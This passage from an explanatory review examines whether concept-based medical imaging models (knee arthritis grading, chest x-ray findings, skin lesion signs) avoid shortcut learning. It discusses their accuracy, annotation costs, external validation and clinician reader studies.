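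Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited images. They tested it on data from other hospitals, so the results are some of the more useful evidence for deployment. It outperformed a similar network trained only on real images for five of the six findings. In the Spanish dataset PadChest, the AUC rose from 0.784 to 0.898 for hernia but fell slightly for lung mass, from 0.841 to 0.833. For pneumonia in CheXpert, it rose only from 0.525 to 0.549, which is still close to chance.

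The network also learned a new shortcut from the edited images. Each edit added only one finding, so the network predicted a finding less often when another was present. The car example had the same gap, since annotators never labeled a frame with both a pedestrian and a red light. Many hospital patients have several conditions, so training images need to include combinations of findings.

### Grading knees through ten findings

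Knee x-rays also contain information unrelated to arthritis. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee x-rays which patients avoid refried beans, and it was moderately accurate. A knee doesn't show what a patient eats, so the network must have used other differences between the patients or their images.

Koh and colleagues tried to restrict a model to medically relevant information by making it base its arthritis grades on ten findings. They used 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running research project. Radiologists grade arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, but the researchers merged the two lowest grades, so their scale runs from 0 to 3. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in the grade.

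| Model | Error in the grade |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 |
| No concept annotations | 0.441 |
| Findings as a separate output | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate, and two of the three training schedules made them slightly more accurate. This is probably because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade.

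The bottleneck model also needed fewer images. It matched the ordinary model with roughly 5,300 training x-rays instead of 21,340. But radiologists have to label each of those x-rays with ten findings as well as a grade, which takes about 58,700 judgments in total, compared with 21,340 for the ordinary model. The saving is worthwhile if x-rays are harder to obtain than radiologists' time.

To simulate a clinician correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted findings with the recorded ones. Correcting two findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They chose in advance which findings to correct, based on which corrections had helped most on validation data. No clinician took part, so the result shows what would happen if a clinician checked those two findings and always agreed with the record. A single radiologist had recorded most of the findings, and another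 might have disagreed.

The paper's appendix explains a more serious weakness in the records. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most findings only in people who had a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers filled in "absent" for eight of the ten findings. Many of the concept annotations for healthy knees are therefore guesses based on low grades. If one of those knees had a small bone spur, a model that detected it would be penalized in training and marked wrong in testing.

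The results also provide little evidence about shortcuts, because the test patients came from the same project as the training patients, even though they were different people. Margeloiu and colleagues later found leakage in the jointly trained version, so its accuracy can't show that it graded knees only through the named findings.

### A knee model from 2026

*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) used much less annotation. The system measures joint space, grades bone spurs at four places and detects hardened bone under the cartilage. Two orthopaedic specialists reviewed annotations for only 400 to 500 images per type of finding, out of 8,260 x-rays.

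The researchers built one model that grades the knee from these measurements alone and another that also receives the x-ray. They compared the models using weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| What the model receives | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.629 |
| Measurements and x-ray | 0.844 |
| The same, with all measurements set to zero | 0.745 |
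| The same, with measurements shuffled between patients | 0.559 |

The drop after shuffling shows that the second model uses the measurements, mainly those of the joint space. With the joint-space measurements set to zero, it recognized none of the most severe cases, down from 88%. Irfan and colleagues conclude that every prediction rests on a chain of findings that a clinician can audit.

That conclusion is too strong for the model they recommend. Even with no measurements, it graded knees better than the model that had only measurements. Much of its information therefore comes directly from the x-ray, so a clinician could check every listed finding and still miss the reason for the grade.

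Some of the listed findings are also unreliable. The system's grades for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone had a kappa of only 0.10, and its AUC for hardened bone was 0.61. These errors barely affect the final grade, but they could mislead a clinician who reads the findings as an explanation.

The findings-only model probably did worse mainly because it identified the findings poorly. Margeloiu and colleagues found that radiologists' findings predicted the grade far better than a model's predicted findings, so a list of findings can be nearly enough to predict the grade if the model recognizes them well.

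### Signs that nobody has named

For other diagnoses, recognizing every listed finding perfectly may still not be enough. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians correctly identify the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time. An earlier network by some of the same researchers used an abnormally narrow windpipe as a sign of worsening chronic lung disease. Most clinicians would leave that sign off a list of relevant findings, so a bottleneck built from their list would have discarded it.

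A fixed list also loses rare signs. Koh and colleagues started with 18 findings but dropped eight, including bone cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The network couldn't learn them well from so few examples, and including them made its grades less accurate.

Wang and colleagues propose *concept credible models*, which can use other features of the image, but training encourages them to rely on known concepts where possible. Suppose that an enlarged heart (the concept) and male sex (the shortcut) always occur together in the training data. A model will make the same predictions on that data whether it puts all its weight on the heart, all of it on sex, or half on each. At a hospital where the two do not always occur together, only the model that puts all its weight on the heart still works.

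Their simpler method trains a bottleneck model first, then trains a second model to predict the errors that remain. Sex can't help predict those errors if it only repeats information the concept already supplies. But if an unnamed sign such as a narrow windpipe is more common in men, sex helps predict the errors, and the shortcut returns.

The other method trains on everything together and adds a penalty to the loss:

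J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where θ_c contains the weights on the known concepts and θₓ the weights on the other image features. The double bars measure the size of the weights. For the enlarged heart and sex, the penalties are:

| Weight on enlarged heart | Weight on sex | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The model therefore relies on the concept when the concept and the narrow windpipe predict the label equally well. It can still use the narrow windpipe if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The researchers make the penalty as strong as they can without making validation accuracy significantly worse than an ordinary model's.

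This assumes that the shortcut does not affect the predicted concepts and that it adds no information about the diagnosis once the concepts are known. Nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is.

The clearest results come from bird photographs. The researchers added different amounts of visual noise to photographs of different species, so that noise became a shortcut, and then removed it for the second test.

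| Model | Species right, with the shortcut | Species right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concepts first, then remaining errors | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Concepts and image, with the penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Both new methods matched the ordinary model's accuracy and the bottleneck's resistance to the shortcut. Like the model in the third row, the knee model from 2026 combines findings with the image and has no such penalty, so having the findings available may not stop it from using any shortcut in its training data.

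Wang and colleagues' x-ray experiment tests the diagnosis of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), although respiratory failure motivates the paper. They selected training patients so that edema was much more common in men, with a correlation of 0.65, then varied this correlation in the test data. The model with the penalty consistently did better than the ordinary models and the bottleneck. All the models got much worse when the correlation reversed, so the penalty reduced reliance on sex but didn't remove it.

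The experiment's "concepts" were also 2,048 features from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, not human annotations. Those features may well encode sex, since Sharma found that chest x-ray foundation models encode it almost perfectly. This would violate the first assumption and could explain some of the remaining errors.

The extra features have the same drawback for verification as the unnamed concepts in the driving experiment, because a checker has no annotations to test them against. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend that experts examine what the extra features represent. If they find a useful sign, designers could annotate it and add it to the list.

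### Skin lesions

Dermatologists already use named signs to diagnose melanoma. The seven-point checklist gives two points each to three major signs, such as a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, and one point each to four minor signs. A total of three or more suggests melanoma. A model trained to recognize the signs could use this scoring rule as its decision layer. A public dataset of 1,011 cases records the seven signs along with the diagnosis.

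SkinCon covers a wider range of skin diseases. Experts annotated 3,230 photographs for 48 signs, such as scaling and erosion, which required about 155,000 judgments. Despite this work, only 22 of the signs appear in at least 50 photographs, so most are too rare to test reliably.

Skin images also contain misleading marks. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists pen marks as a known shortcut, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical markings on the skin. Doctors tend to mark lesions that worry them, so a mark can predict melanoma. A ruler beside the lesion can also predict it.

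Concept annotations don't automatically prevent shortcut learning. If doctors more often place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, a concept extractor could use the ruler as evidence of a blue-whitish veil, just as a driving extractor might use a crossing as evidence of a pedestrian. A direct test is to add a ruler to photographs of harmless moles and see whether the predicted signs change.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

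Showing clinicians the predicted findings could help them catch a model's mistakes, or it could make wrong answers more convincing. In a 2024 reader study led by Tirtha Chanda, more than 100 dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas without help, with a model's diagnosis, and with a diagnosis plus an explanation that named and located the relevant signs. The model's diagnosis made the dermatologists more accurate. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it made them more confident and increased their trust in the model.

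Greater trust is useful only if it depends on whether the model is right. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and clinicians alone are right in 80. If explanations lead the clinicians to agree with the model every time, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they repeat all ten of its mistakes, including any they would have caught alone. This would look like a success in a study that reports only overall accuracy. Reader studies should also report how often clinicians reject the model's wrong answers.

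A knee model can output a plausible finding that had almost no effect on its grade, and a skin model can predict the right sign because of a ruler in the image. Either explanation may look reasonable to an expert who can't see how the model produced it.

### Results from other hospitals

Koh and colleagues, Irfan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all took their test images from the same collections as their training images, so the concept-based models in this section have not had the kind of external test that exposed the hospital shortcut in pneumonia networks. Irfan and colleagues state that their system still needs validation elsewhere, including in the Indonesian clinics for which they designed it.

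Studies of ordinary networks suggest that results often change in a new hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined demographic shortcuts in x-rays, skin images and eye images. They corrected the resulting unfairness on data like the training data, but the correction did not reliably carry over to new settings. Broad training doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest x-ray foundation model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists'.

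*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that most of the accuracy of COVID-19 networks came from shortcuts. It warns that a good result at another hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same ones may work there too. For instance, chest drains are a sign of treatment for a collapsed lung in every hospital, so a model that relies on them to detect collapsed lungs could also do well at a new hospital.

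The clinical evidence for concept supervision is therefore still weak. It shows that models can grade accurately from named findings when radiologists define the grade by those findings, and that corrections would help if clinicians made them accurately. To show that concept annotations prevent shortcuts, researchers would need to train the same network with and without them, compare the two versions at new hospitals, and report separate results for patients whose images lack the usual drains, marks or rulers.
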